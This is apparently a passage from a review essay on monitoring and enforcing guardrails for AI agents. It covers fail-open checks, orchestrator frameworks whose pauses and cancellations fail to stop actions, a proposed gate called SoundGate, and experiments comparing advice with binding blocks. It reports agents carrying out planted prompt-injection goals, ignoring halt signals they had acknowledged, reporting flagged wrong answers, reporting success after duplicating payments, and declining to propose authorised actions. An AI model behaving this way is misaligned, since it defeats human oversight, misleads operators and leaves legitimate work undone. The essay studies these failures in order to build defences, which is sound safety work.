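Software may also record a failed check as a permission, which hides the failure from any later count. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The check asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy, and returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if the software cannot parse it, or if the request fails. Five of the check's six possible exits allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported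 an error, but it never does, because it returns errors as ordinary permissions. A log of its verdicts would therefore make the check look as if it were always available.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and miss a verdict that the monitor did return. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), researchers read a guard model's verdict from the probabilities it assigned to the words "safe" and "unsafe", or their equivalents. One guard wrote two line breaks before its verdict, so the first position held no verdict, and reading the probabilities there gave a block rate of zero even though the guard blocks almost everything. The researchers now also report how much probability falls on the two labels, and treat a low value as a format failure.

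Small conventions can settle these cases unnoticed. Ray asks judges for a risk score and gives a malformed or refused reply a neutral 0.5. The gate blocks any action scoring at or above its threshold, so such a reply blocks the action if the threshold is 0.5 (fail-closed) and allows it if the threshold is 0.7 (fail-open). Some test cases drop out before the monitor can judge them. *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences on proposed tool calls, but could test Claude Code's auto mode only on calls that its agent actually issued. The agent never issued some of them, so auto mode's score covers fewer calls than the others, as the paper discloses.

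### What a blocked agent does next

A static evaluation tests the monitor on recorded actions, which show only what the agent did when nobody stopped it. After a real block, the agent may give up, ask the user, or propose something else. In a closed-loop evaluation, the monitor's decisions affect the run, and the agent responds to them.

Ray proves that static results do not always predict closed-loop results. The proof uses two systems that each make two proposals. In both, the first proposal is a violation with probability *q*, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores do not distinguish violations from harmless actions. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. Without blocking, the two systems therefore produce identical recordings and receive identical scores. They differ only after a block, when the first system proposes a harmless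 action and the second proposes a new violation with probability *p*.

A gate that must let no violation through has to block the first proposal in both systems. In the first system it can then stop blocking, so the expected number of harmless proposals it blocks is 1 − *q*. In the second system it must block again, so the expected number is (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*). If *p* and *q* are both one half, the second system loses twice as many harmless actions for the same safety. No statistical method could detect this difference from the recordings and scores, however many there were, because both systems produce the same data.

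Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions. Without a gate, the agent carried out the planted goal in 45 of 949 runs. A gate with a small judge model reduced this to 4 runs, but it blocked 78 percent of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A gate with a larger model and a higher threshold blocked 12 percent of the calls, and the agent still carried out the planted goal in 30 runs, a reduction that might be due to chance.

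Ray then compared runs with and without each gate on the same 389 pairs of task and goal. With the first gate, 34 pairs had the harmful outcome only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the second gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes from the 5 and the 22 that blocking diverted the agent into new harm. That seems too strong, because the runs were not fully repeatable. Without any gate, the agent had 45 harmful runs on these pairs the first time and 38 the second, so at least 7 outcomes changed with no gate involved. Repeating the ungated runs several times would show how many of the 22 to attribute to blocking. The proof that static scores can mislead doesn't depend on this experiment, but how often they mislead in practice is less clear.

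AttriGuard did better in Ahad and colleagues' closed-loop runs than a static test might suggest. On 14 natural tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's request, it cut the rate of the unauthorised outcome they tracked from 24.3 to 2.9 percent, though it blocked barely a third of the unauthorised calls in the constructed cases. The tasks and measures differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither could have been predicted well from the other. In the version they tested, a block could also change whether a later sensitive call got the usual check, so enforcing one verdict can alter the formula's coverage term for a later call.

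Blocking may also prevent useful work, a loss that no recording would show. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared a coding agent with and without learned guardrails, and three reviewers classified 300 runs. In 55 of them, the guardrails prevented legitimate work, which the paper attributes mainly to agents abandoning feasible tasks after a block. Its scoring also has a category for abnormal behaviour that appears only with the guardrails on, which a static test cannot detect.

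Retries also affect safety, because a monitor that blocks one violating proposal may miss a revised one. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, the guardrail's score depends only on its label for each action. When the same guardrail protects a running agent, a block returns an explanation, and the agent may revise its proposal up to twice. If all three proposals are violations and the monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If the agent repeats the same proposal and the monitor repeats its verdict, the chance stays at 5 percent. Auto mode also limits retries by handing control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

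Static tests are sound for guardrails that can only end the run. According to *SafeMCP* (2026), such a guardrail will perform the same on recorded runs as it would live, because its intervention only cuts the run short. This answers Ray's objection for these guardrails, since nothing follows a block. The argument requires that the run really ends, so it doesn't apply to the many products that return a refusal and let the agent continue.

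### The case for scoring detection alone

Researchers have good reasons to leave enforcement out of a monitor's score. The same monitor may be used in several orchestrators, and it would be odd to rate it lower because one of them doesn't enforce its blocks. Testing on recorded actions also lets researchers change one thing at a time. In the study of permission checkers in coding agents, adding to each request an explicit statement of what the user had authorised cut the miss rate of Qwen Code's checker from 80 to 20 percent on the same recorded actions. Live runs would have mixed this effect with changes in the agents' behaviour.

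Enforcement is also mostly ordinary engineering. A developer can test whether a framework recognises a particular form of refusal by using a dummy monitor that blocks everything, since the result does not depend on how capable the monitor is. Judging whether an action exceeds what the user wanted is a research problem, and at present errors in that judgement often cause more of the harm. Across ten settings in the same study, the checkers missed between 29 and 87 percent of violations before the researchers added the statement, so a 3 percent loss in enforcement can seem minor by comparison.

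I find this convincing for comparing monitors, but weaker for claims about deployed systems, and it weakens further as monitors improve.

With the illustrative values for the other terms, a detection rate of 83 percent leaves 21.5 percent of violations taking effect, not far above the 17 percent implied by the detection score. At a detection rate of 99 percent, 6.4 percent take effect, more than six times the implied 1 percent. Separate testing also can't show how an agent responds to a block, because that depends on the agent and the monitor together.

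An evaluation on recorded actions therefore supports the sentence "the monitor flagged 95 percent of the violations in this set". To replace "flagged" with "prevents", a developer needs the coverage, availability and enforcement rates of a named deployment, with its particular orchestrator and tools. The developer can't safely assume that any of these rates is 100 percent. Khan, for example, found failures in stop functions, which lower the enforcement rate. The developer must also report what happens when no verdict arrives and how many actions that affected. If the agent can continue after a block, the claim needs closed-loop runs too.

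Several proposals for reporting standards include parts of this. Ray asks for the miss and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use, and for paired runs with and without blocking if the agent can observe the block, but does not list availability or enforcement. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, point out that benchmark scores often ignore whether a claimed guardrail ran before the action. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, therefore lists the accuracy of interventions separately from the evidence that would let an outsider check which rule fired and whether the guardrail ran. Even that evidence does not show that the action never happened, because a guardrail can run and return a block that has no effect.

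*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, gives an example of evidence that a flagged action was stopped. One agent tried a destructive operation on a mock service, and the gate denied the request seven times. The denials appear in the gate's log, and the operation is absent from the mock service's separate log. Without the second log, we would know only that the gate denied the requests, not that it prevented the operation. Seven denials are too few to establish how often blocks fail, however. If each block had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all seven would still hold almost half the time.

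## Experiments on pausing, rejecting, cancelling and timing out

In July 2026, Khan, an independent researcher, studied enforcement in six open-source frameworks for building orchestrators, without using a language model. These frameworks let a developer pause a run until a person approves or rejects an action, cancel the run, or set a deadline for it. Khan tested whether actions still happen after each kind of stop.

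### Four conditions for a stop

Khan's tests use four conditions, one for each way of stopping an action. An action is "gated" if it is supposed to wait for a person.

- B1 (approval): no gated action of the run takes effect between the pause and the person's decision.
- B2 (rejection): a rejected action never takes effect.
- B3 (resuming): each action takes effect at most once.
- B4 (cancellation and timeout): once the caller has learned of the stop, no further action of the run takes effect.

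An action takes effect at its commit point, so a cancelled tool may keep computing as long as it sends nothing. The four conditions do not require anyone to decide on a held action, so an orchestrator that held every action forever would satisfy them.

No framework promises these conditions in a specification. Khan infers them from function names and from documentation, such as LangGraph's phrase "pause graph execution at specific points". Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators would expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs. The inference is strongest for B4, because a person who cancels a payment run and reads that it has stopped is unlikely to expect a payment a second later. It is weaker for B1, because a pause could reasonably apply to one action or to the whole run.

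For each framework and type of failure, Khan wrote a small program with ordinary functions in place of the model. Its tools only add a line to a log at the point where a real tool would commit, so the log shows when and how often each action took effect. Khan defined a violation in advance, so each result is a yes or no. The results were the same in at least three computing environments. These programs are good evidence that a failure exists, but they can't show how often it happens in use.

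Khan chose six frameworks that organise parallel work differently. LangGraph advances in steps and runs all the branches of a step together. LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between components, and OpenAI's Agents SDK can run several tool calls from one model reply. The other two are CrewAI, which assigns roles and tasks to a group of agents, and LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

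### A parallel action during an approval pause

Suppose the payments assistant proposes two actions in one reply: closing a supplier's account, which needs approval, and emailing the supplier that the account is closed. The orchestrator starts both in the same step. The closure pauses for approval, but the email is on a separate branch, which continues and sends it. The user sees the approval request only after the email has gone out, and rejects it. The account stays open, but the supplier has an email saying that it is closed.

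Khan found this failure, called a sibling leak, in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. CrewAI's function for human input asks for feedback only after the tool has run, so Khan left it out of the comparison. A faster user would not help, because in every failing run the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any software that could deliver a decision. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

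To find out when the failure occurs, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request and up to three actions. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during it, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch. A developer can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by placing the approval request in an earlier step than the action.

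In Khan's tests, the action that runs during the pause has no approval request of its own and runs while another action awaits approval. If a pause is supposed to stop the whole run, B1 fails. If it is supposed to stop only the action awaiting approval, the frameworks worked as configured, because nobody had required approval for the email. An action running while its own approval request was pending would be much worse, but Khan's tests don't show this.

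Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that case in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They gave orchestrators pairs of proposed order cancellations, each with its own approval request, and either approved both or approved one and rejected the other. When they replayed saved proposals through LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK, all 36 runs with each of two models ended as the decisions required, and so did the valid runs with a third. The sample is small, but it suggests that these two frameworks hold an action when the approval is attached to that action.

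### Actions repeated on resuming

When a person approves a paused LangGraph run, the framework restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If the step sends an email and then asks for approval, the email goes out twice, which violates B3. Khan observed this in both the Python and JavaScript versions. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so a developer who has read it can put the email after the approval request or in an earlier step.

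Three other frameworks did not repeat any actions in Khan's tests. Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK save the results of completed work with the paused run, and LlamaIndex restores its progress from a saved record.

A common suggestion is to move agents to a "durable execution" engine, which records the result of every completed action so that a program can resume after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on one such engine, Temporal, and found that it prevented the repetition but not the other failures. A parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for a decision, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or a timeout. Khan does not count the parallel action as a departure from Temporal's documentation, which does not suggest that waiting for a decision pauses parallel work.

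### Actions after a cancellation or a timeout

Many tools run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that keeps a slow call from freezing the rest of the program. Suppose a tool on such a thread is preparing a payment when the user cancels the run. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread keeps running and sends the payment half a second later. Khan calls this a cancellation orphan and found it in all five Python frameworks.

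LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK all stopped the same action when Khan wrote the tool as asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt while it waits. JavaScript cannot interrupt such code, and in LangGraph.js the action still took place. Whether the cancel button works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the person pressing the button cannot know.

Joshi independently found the same failure in Crewroom. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-shot mode, the tool immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but it still ran to completion in all three attempts. Besides the unwanted action being carried out, the model would have received a false account of what had happened.

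Results for timeouts varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside, as a developer would have to. The caller received a timeout error, but the action still took effect afterwards. This partly tests Python's deadlines rather than the frameworks. CrewAI has its own time limit, but it reported the timeout only after the overdue work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway. OpenAI's SDK stopped asynchronous tools on time and rejects timeout settings for synchronous tools. Rejecting them is a sound design because the developer discovers the limitation while building the agent.

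The table gives Khan's results for the versions tested.

| Framework | Parallel action during approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Runs | Yes | Lands from a worker thread; asynchronous tool stops | Lands (outside deadline) |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Runs | No | Lands from a worker thread | Stops |
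| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Runs | No | Lands from a worker thread; asynchronous tool stops | Lands (outside deadline) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Runs | No | Lands from a worker thread; asynchronous tool stops | Asynchronous tool stops; SDK refuses timeouts on synchronous tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before the action | Not tested | Lands | Lands before a delayed timeout report |
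| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Runs | Yes | Lands, even from an asynchronous tool | Lands |

A rejection came too late wherever the first column shows "Runs", so B2 failed in the same five frameworks as B1. Khan counts this as a consequence of the parallel failure, not a separate fault.

These results make it hard to give a framework a single enforcement rate. In LangGraph, a pause held every later action on the same branch, but a cancellation did not stop the action on a worker thread.

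Stopping only one tool or one agent may also be too narrow a response. *Airlock* describes a smart-home service in which one agent writes a faulty device schedule and a second agent reads it. When the alarm came late, the second agent had already read the schedule, so blocking the faulty output left 13 wrong lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing. Across this service and seven other test workflows, the agents had already issued only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alarm came. Cancelling queued actions would have missed nearly all of them, because the agents had not yet proposed them. Stopping the whole team of agents prevented the wrong lamp commands, but it also shut down the assistant that answered users' questions.

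### How often models trigger the parallel failure

The parallel failure can occur only when a model proposes several actions at once. Khan wrote ten tasks and counted how often models put a consequential call, such as a refund, in the same reply as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14 percent of 1,000 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent.

Three other models almost never combined the calls when Khan reached them through a shared routing service. But on that service they also never combined two harmless lookups, so their low rates are not evidence of caution. Through other providers, Llama 3.3 combined the calls in 8 percent of usable runs, a newer Gemini model in 2 percent, and a newer DeepSeek model in none. Rates varied widely between tasks. On one clean-up task, the rate was 75 percent for GPT-4o and 90 percent for Llama.

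Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on the three tasks that had triggered the plan most often. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18 percent), the consequential action took effect during an approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The action took effect during a pause in every run in which the model combined the calls.

Combining the calls caused a failure every time because Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the approval had been attached to the refund, the lookup would have run during the pause and the refund would have waited. The 18 percent figure from the 215 runs is therefore the rate at which models combined calls on tasks chosen to provoke it, and not an estimate of how often actions with an approval request run without approval.

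Khan also tested models on τ-bench, a benchmark written by others that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 replies containing a consequential call, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. If the replies were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true rate of mixed replies of up to about 4 percent. Khan concludes that the gap is latent in ordinary use because models tend to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time, although nothing in the frameworks makes them do so.

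Replies with two consequential actions matter more, because approving or rejecting one does not stop the other. GPT-4o produced such replies in 9 of its 52 cases on τ-bench. Claude produced none in 19 cases, which are too few to rule out a rate above 10 percent. The rate depends heavily on the task. Khan wrote five tasks that each require two independent actions, such as deploying software and announcing the release, and GPT-4o issued both in one reply in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions, though in many of them one action may have to wait for the other.

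GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its habits are a poor guide to current agents. Khan didn't test whether a model changes how it groups its calls after it has encountered an approval request. These figures show that a model's habit of acting one step at a time can disappear when the task or model changes, so it can't replace requiring approval for each action that needs it.

### Public reports and the frameworks' responses

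To see whether users run into these failures, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and classified 13 reports as direct cases. The reports date from March 2025 onwards and come from the LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex trackers. Five concern parallel approval requests, six repetition on resuming, and two cancellation. One describes a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test, but its pass may not hold for every kind of handler.

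The reports are good evidence that people run into repetition and failed cancellations, but weaker evidence about parallel actions. The five reports on parallel actions describe approvals that the software routed to the wrong request or lost track of, and none describes an action that ran while the user was still deciding. Khan suggests that users may never notice such an action or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but such actions may also be rare. The 13 reports can't show which is true, because nobody knows how many runs they come from and most concern the framework with the largest issue tracker.

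By Khan's account, LangGraph's maintainers have fixed parts of the problem. They merged a change for steps with a single approval request, and three bugs in the routing of parallel requests were closed in January 2026. A maintainer's issue about steps with several pending requests was still open in July. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph saves its state can make a completed action run again on one machine but not on another. Several developers reproduced this, and three proposed changes would correct the order in which LangGraph saves its records. These responses support Khan's diagnosis that actions are repeated, but they don't show that the maintainers accept the broader claim that a pause should stop every parallel action.

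Deng and colleagues tested more orchestrators in autumn 2026 and found that approvals could also get lost. CrewAI 1.15.37, a later version than Khan's, can wait for a person's feedback at a step in a workflow. None of the 672 rejected actions ran, but 336 of the 672 approved actions didn't run either, because CrewAI recorded the approval and then did not schedule the step again. With Deng and colleagues' fix, all 672 approved actions ran. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when one reply contained two approvals, only one of the two approved actions ran. This happened in all three tasks they tried, with each of three models.

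Losing an approval is usually safer than ignoring a rejection, but not when the approved action is meant to stop something. For example, if the user approves cancelling two payments and the orchestrator cancels only one, the other is still sent.

Deng and colleagues also found rejections that did not stop the action in workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting software services into automatic workflows. Of the 59 user-published workflows they could compare, four performed the protected action after the reviewer chose "Reject". Three of these never checked the reviewer's answer before they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post. The fourth followed the correct branch for a rejection, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". These faults are in the individual workflows, not in n8n. The selection favoured workflows whose approval path was easy to interpret,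 so 4 in 59 is not an estimate for workflows in general. But other people wrote and published these workflows, so they are better evidence of ordinary mistakes than programs built to expose a fault.

An approval can also go out of date. Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer in Agno, another agent framework, on condition that a minimum balance remained. Before the run resumed, a second authorised payment reduced the balance so that the condition no longer held. Agno still carried out the transfer in all four runs of this test with each model. In another test, the user withdrew approval for a transfer in a new message, but Agno made the transfer before processing the message. An approval for the payments assistant would therefore need a last check, just before the commit point, that the balance still meets the condition and that the user has not withdrawn the approval.

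### Retrying an action that has already happened

An action that takes effect after a timeout can do further damage if the agent relies on the error message and tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this with six simulated services, including billing and email, and a hidden record of every action that took effect. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. Li ran nine models for a total of 25,930 episodes and injected faults at the services.

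When a payment had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models paid twice in 0.5 percent of episodes, because they checked the account first. When the payment was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56 percent of episodes. They checked, found nothing, and tried again before the original request arrived. Across the study, agents reported success in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

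Li proves that better checking cannot guarantee that an agent pays exactly once after a payment request times out. The request may be lost for good, or it may commit after a long delay. Until it commits, the account looks the same in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must eventually pay again. If the request is only delayed but has not committed by then, the agent has the same information and also pays again, and the first payment commits later. The agent can avoid paying twice only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before retrying, and few services publish this limit.

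The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out at most one request per key, so a late original and its retry result in one payment. When Li let every service accept the keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. The choice among three production orchestrators made little difference. Preventing double payments therefore depends largely on the payment service, which the agent's developer may not control.

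An idempotency key prevents a second payment but doesn't reveal whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separated the two problems by interrupting an orchestrator at chosen moments and comparing its records with those of the system it acted on. In 200 cases with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler designs each repeated the action 117 times, and the full design never did. Xu then switched off only the part that checks the target system after a crash to find out what happened. The orchestrator still never repeated the action, but in all 100 crashes that came after the action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

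The full design processed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as finished only if a record had been stored, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Xu built all the designs and reused 24 constructed cases throughout, so the zeros show that the mechanism works as intended but don't measure how often real orchestrators repeat actions.

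"Cancelled" and "timed out" often mean only that the orchestrator has stopped waiting. A truthful message would tell the model that the outcome is unknown until someone has checked with the bank.

### SoundGate

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must ask before it commits an action. A request names the run, carries a key that identifies the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate checks these points in order:

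1. If the run has been cancelled, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with this run and key, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The tool may act only after SoundGate releases the action. A worker thread that keeps running after a cancellation can therefore finish its computation, but SoundGate refuses its late request for the payment. When a step restarts, SoundGate refuses the second email as a duplicate. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks, and in a repeat of the 1,200 live runs, no action took effect during a pause.

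Khan argues that some such check is needed. If the branches of a step can commit actions in parallel, and an approval request stops only its own branch, there are three options. The framework can make all actions in the step wait for the approval, which gives up the parallelism. It can let some actions commit during the pause. Or a component outside the step's schedule can decide on each action before it commits. Framework makers could build that component themselves, but Khan puts it outside the framework so that one gate can serve several frameworks and does not depend on each maintainer's fixes.

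The comparison on parallel actions is less favourable to SoundGate than its zero in 1,200 runs suggests. Its published procedure does not record whether a run is paused, and it holds an action only if the request marks that action as needing approval. In the earlier example, the email to the supplier would still go out during the pause unless the developer had also marked emails. The zero therefore reflects this extra marking as well as the gate. The tests by Deng and colleagues suggest that LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK can also hold an action that has its own approval request. SoundGate's advantage is clearer for cancellation, where it can refuse an action from a thread that the framework cannot stop.

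Khan's verification of the gate's decision logic was unusually thorough. Machine-checked proofs establish the safety properties for an abstract model of the logic, with any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of a smaller version covered about 75 million states and found no violations. To check that the real program matches the model, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference. Earlier rounds of testing and checking had exposed two faults, including a way to release a held action by resubmitting it with approval turned off. The proofs don't cover the tools that are supposed to call the gate, or the network and operating system it runs on.

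SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 simulated customer-service episodes, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each consequential action, while a whole episode took more than half a minute. It released all 20 legitimate actions in that test. A version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that it survives a crash, typically adds 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are far shorter than the time a person takes to decide. If the gate is down, the tools must block the actions it would have checked.

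SoundGate can't recall an action it has released, so B4 holds only for actions that reach the gate after the cancellation. Some actions commit in several stages, such as reserving money on a card and later collecting it. Each stage needs its own request, and rejecting the second request leaves the money reserved.

The larger condition is complete mediation. The code that makes a tool request approval from the gate is only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to add it to every tool that can affect the outside world. In Khan's stronger arrangement, the operating system blocks all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. If the developer forgets to add the code to a payment tool, the tool then fails with an error on first use instead of paying without approval. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions.

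*Guarded Commits* (2026) uses a different design but arrives at the same condition. The design records a person's approval of an action, such as a change to a shared code base, and checks that approval when the change is about to commit. This works only if the component that makes the check is the only holder of the credential for merging code. An agent with its own copy could call the merge function directly, and the recorded decision would have no effect.

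## Experiments comparing advice with a binding block

A developer could show the monitor's verdict to the agent and let it decide whether to proceed, instead of putting a gate in front of every tool. Several 2026 experiments test whether that is enough, and a 2006 hospital trial tested much the same question on doctors.

### The same verdict as advice and as a block

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares advice with a binding block, using the same monitor for both. An API is the interface through which one program requests data from another. It fails silently when it ignores part of a request but returns an ordinary-looking answer. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue for the number of human liver samples, but uses a slightly wrong name for the organ filter because the documentation does. Some APIs reject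 the unknown name, but others drop the filter and return the number of all human samples. Dip and colleagues tried plausible mistakes on 15 public research APIs. Eleven failed silently on at least one of the mistakes, with counts up to 691 times too large.

In the main experiment, agents were asked how many records in a purpose-built catalogue of 400 met two or three conditions. Seven open-weight models each did 36 tasks twice under each of six kinds of fault, and twice with no fault. A faulty service returned the same wrong count however often the agent asked. With no monitor, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0 percent of faulted runs, ranging from 32 percent for the best model to 87 percent for the worst.

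The monitor was a language model that judged whether each count was trustworthy. In some conditions it also received evidence from a consistency check, which relies on the fact that records with a property and records without it must add up to the total. If *N*(*F*) is the number of records that meet conditions *F*, and *C* is one more condition, then

*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*).

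If there are 100 human samples and 30 of them are from the liver, a working API returns 30 for the liver, 70 for all other organs and 100 for the total. An API that ignores the organ filter returns 100 each time, so the first two counts don't add up to the third. The orchestrator sends the extra queries itself.

Dip and colleagues also tested the verdict both as advice to the agent, which could disregard it, and as a block, which made the orchestrator withhold the flagged count and refuse it as a final answer. The last row of the table is their own system, SilentGuard, which doesn't use the judge and withholds any count that fails the check.

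| Condition | Wrong (fault) | Correct (fault) | No count given (fault) | Correct (no fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Judge without evidence, advises | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Judge without evidence, blocks | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| Judge with evidence, advises | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Judge with evidence, blocks | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
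| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

When the judge had evidence, enforcing its verdict cut wrong answers from 71.2 to 6.1 percent. When the verdict was only advice, the judge flagged 82.4 percent of faulted runs, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of the flagged runs. The agents did notice warnings in a related condition, where the check itself issued them. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

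The agents may have assumed that they had to give a number. When Dip and colleagues added a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1 to 18.2 percent. Advice can therefore work, but the result varied widely by model. One model still answered wrongly 59 percent of the time, while another never did. With SilentGuard, no model answered wrongly more than 4 percent of the time.

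Results were just as uneven for three GPT-5.6 models that Dip and colleagues added later. A warning cut wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 percent for one model, but another's rate rose from 59.0 to 63.2 percent. Warnings also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1 to 71.8 percent. This drop in accuracy is hard to explain because the runs took place on a company platform whose logs Dip and colleagues can't release.

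### Blocking without evidence, and withholding right answers

Without the consistency check, enforcement made almost no difference (71.7 against 70.8 percent wrong). A silently wrong count is still a well-formed number, so the judge had no way to distinguish it from a correct one. An older method that learns rules from clean responses also failed to detect the faults reliably. It raised an alarm in 3.5 percent of faulted runs and 6.2 percent of clean ones, and enforcing its alarms left 70.9 percent of answers wrong. In the formula *c·a·r·e*, the product is close to zero whenever the detection rate is, even if enforcement is perfect.

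Blocking with evidence also reduced correct answers under faults, from 16.4 to 3.5 percent. Most blocks replaced a wrong answer with no answer, because the fault was permanent and retrying could not help. But the check can also fail when the reported count is right and the API's error is in one of the extra queries.

In a second test, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the orchestrator without a model. Without SilentGuard, 132 answers were wrong and 84 were right. SilentGuard withheld 122 of the 216 answers. Of those, 79 were wrong and 43, more than a third, were right. It also released 53 wrong answers, all from faults that keep the sums consistent.

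A block can increase correct answers if the agent is able to fix the problem. In a test on nine real APIs, with one filter name altered in the documentation, SilentGuard blocked requests that used an unknown name before they ran, and correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. A simple check against each API's published list of names did equally well, so this gain didn't require a sophisticated monitor.

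The details of the block also matter. In one variant, the orchestrator accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. Wrong answers reached 24.8 percent for one model, partly because agents kept sending other queries until one passed the check.

Withholding a count denies an action only after it has happened, which would be too late to stop a payment. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents often disregard correct warnings, but weaker evidence about stopping actions with outside effects.

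### The same rule in the prompt and at the tool

Other experiments compare a rule in the agent's instructions with the same rule enforced where the agent calls its tools. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026), four models given a rule in the prompt carried out 0, 0, 28 and 1 unauthorised actions. When the rule was enforced at the tool, none carried out any. Two of the models didn't need enforcement on these tasks, but a developer would have had to test the models to find out which two.

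Under enforcement, one model completed 27 of 36 authorised tasks, compared with 34 with the full skill in place. The gate denied no authorised proposals. The loss arose earlier, mostly because the model declined to propose the action. Anyone measuring only task completion would have mistaken this loss for false alarms by the gate.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports a larger effect for six data-handling rules. When the rules were only in the prompt, restricted data entered the agent's context in 52.1 percent of cases. Enforcement reduced this to zero, but the share of fulfilled requests also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. Part of that drop is intended, because the measure also counts fulfilled requests that the policy should have stopped.

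A request to stop can fail even when the agent acknowledges it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt signal to agents that were partway through a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini continued in all 40 runs, including the 20 in which the signal was in the prompt and they acknowledged it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80 percent of the time. These models are old and newer ones may behave better, but an operator who relies on such a signal has to retest it whenever the model changes.

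*AgentLTL* (2026) seems to offer contrary evidence. When agents broke rules about the order or number of calls, they repeated the same call after a warning in fewer than 1.1 percent of cases. But these warnings came with a block, so the result shows how agents respond to a refusal, not whether they would have followed advice. A revised call would also have counted as compliance even if it broke the same rule.

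### Blocks that help the agent finish its task

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case in which a gate improved task success as well as safety. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark that Khan used. The τ²-bench tools carry out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a ticket against the airline's policy without getting an error. In 78 percent of the failed runs they studied, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

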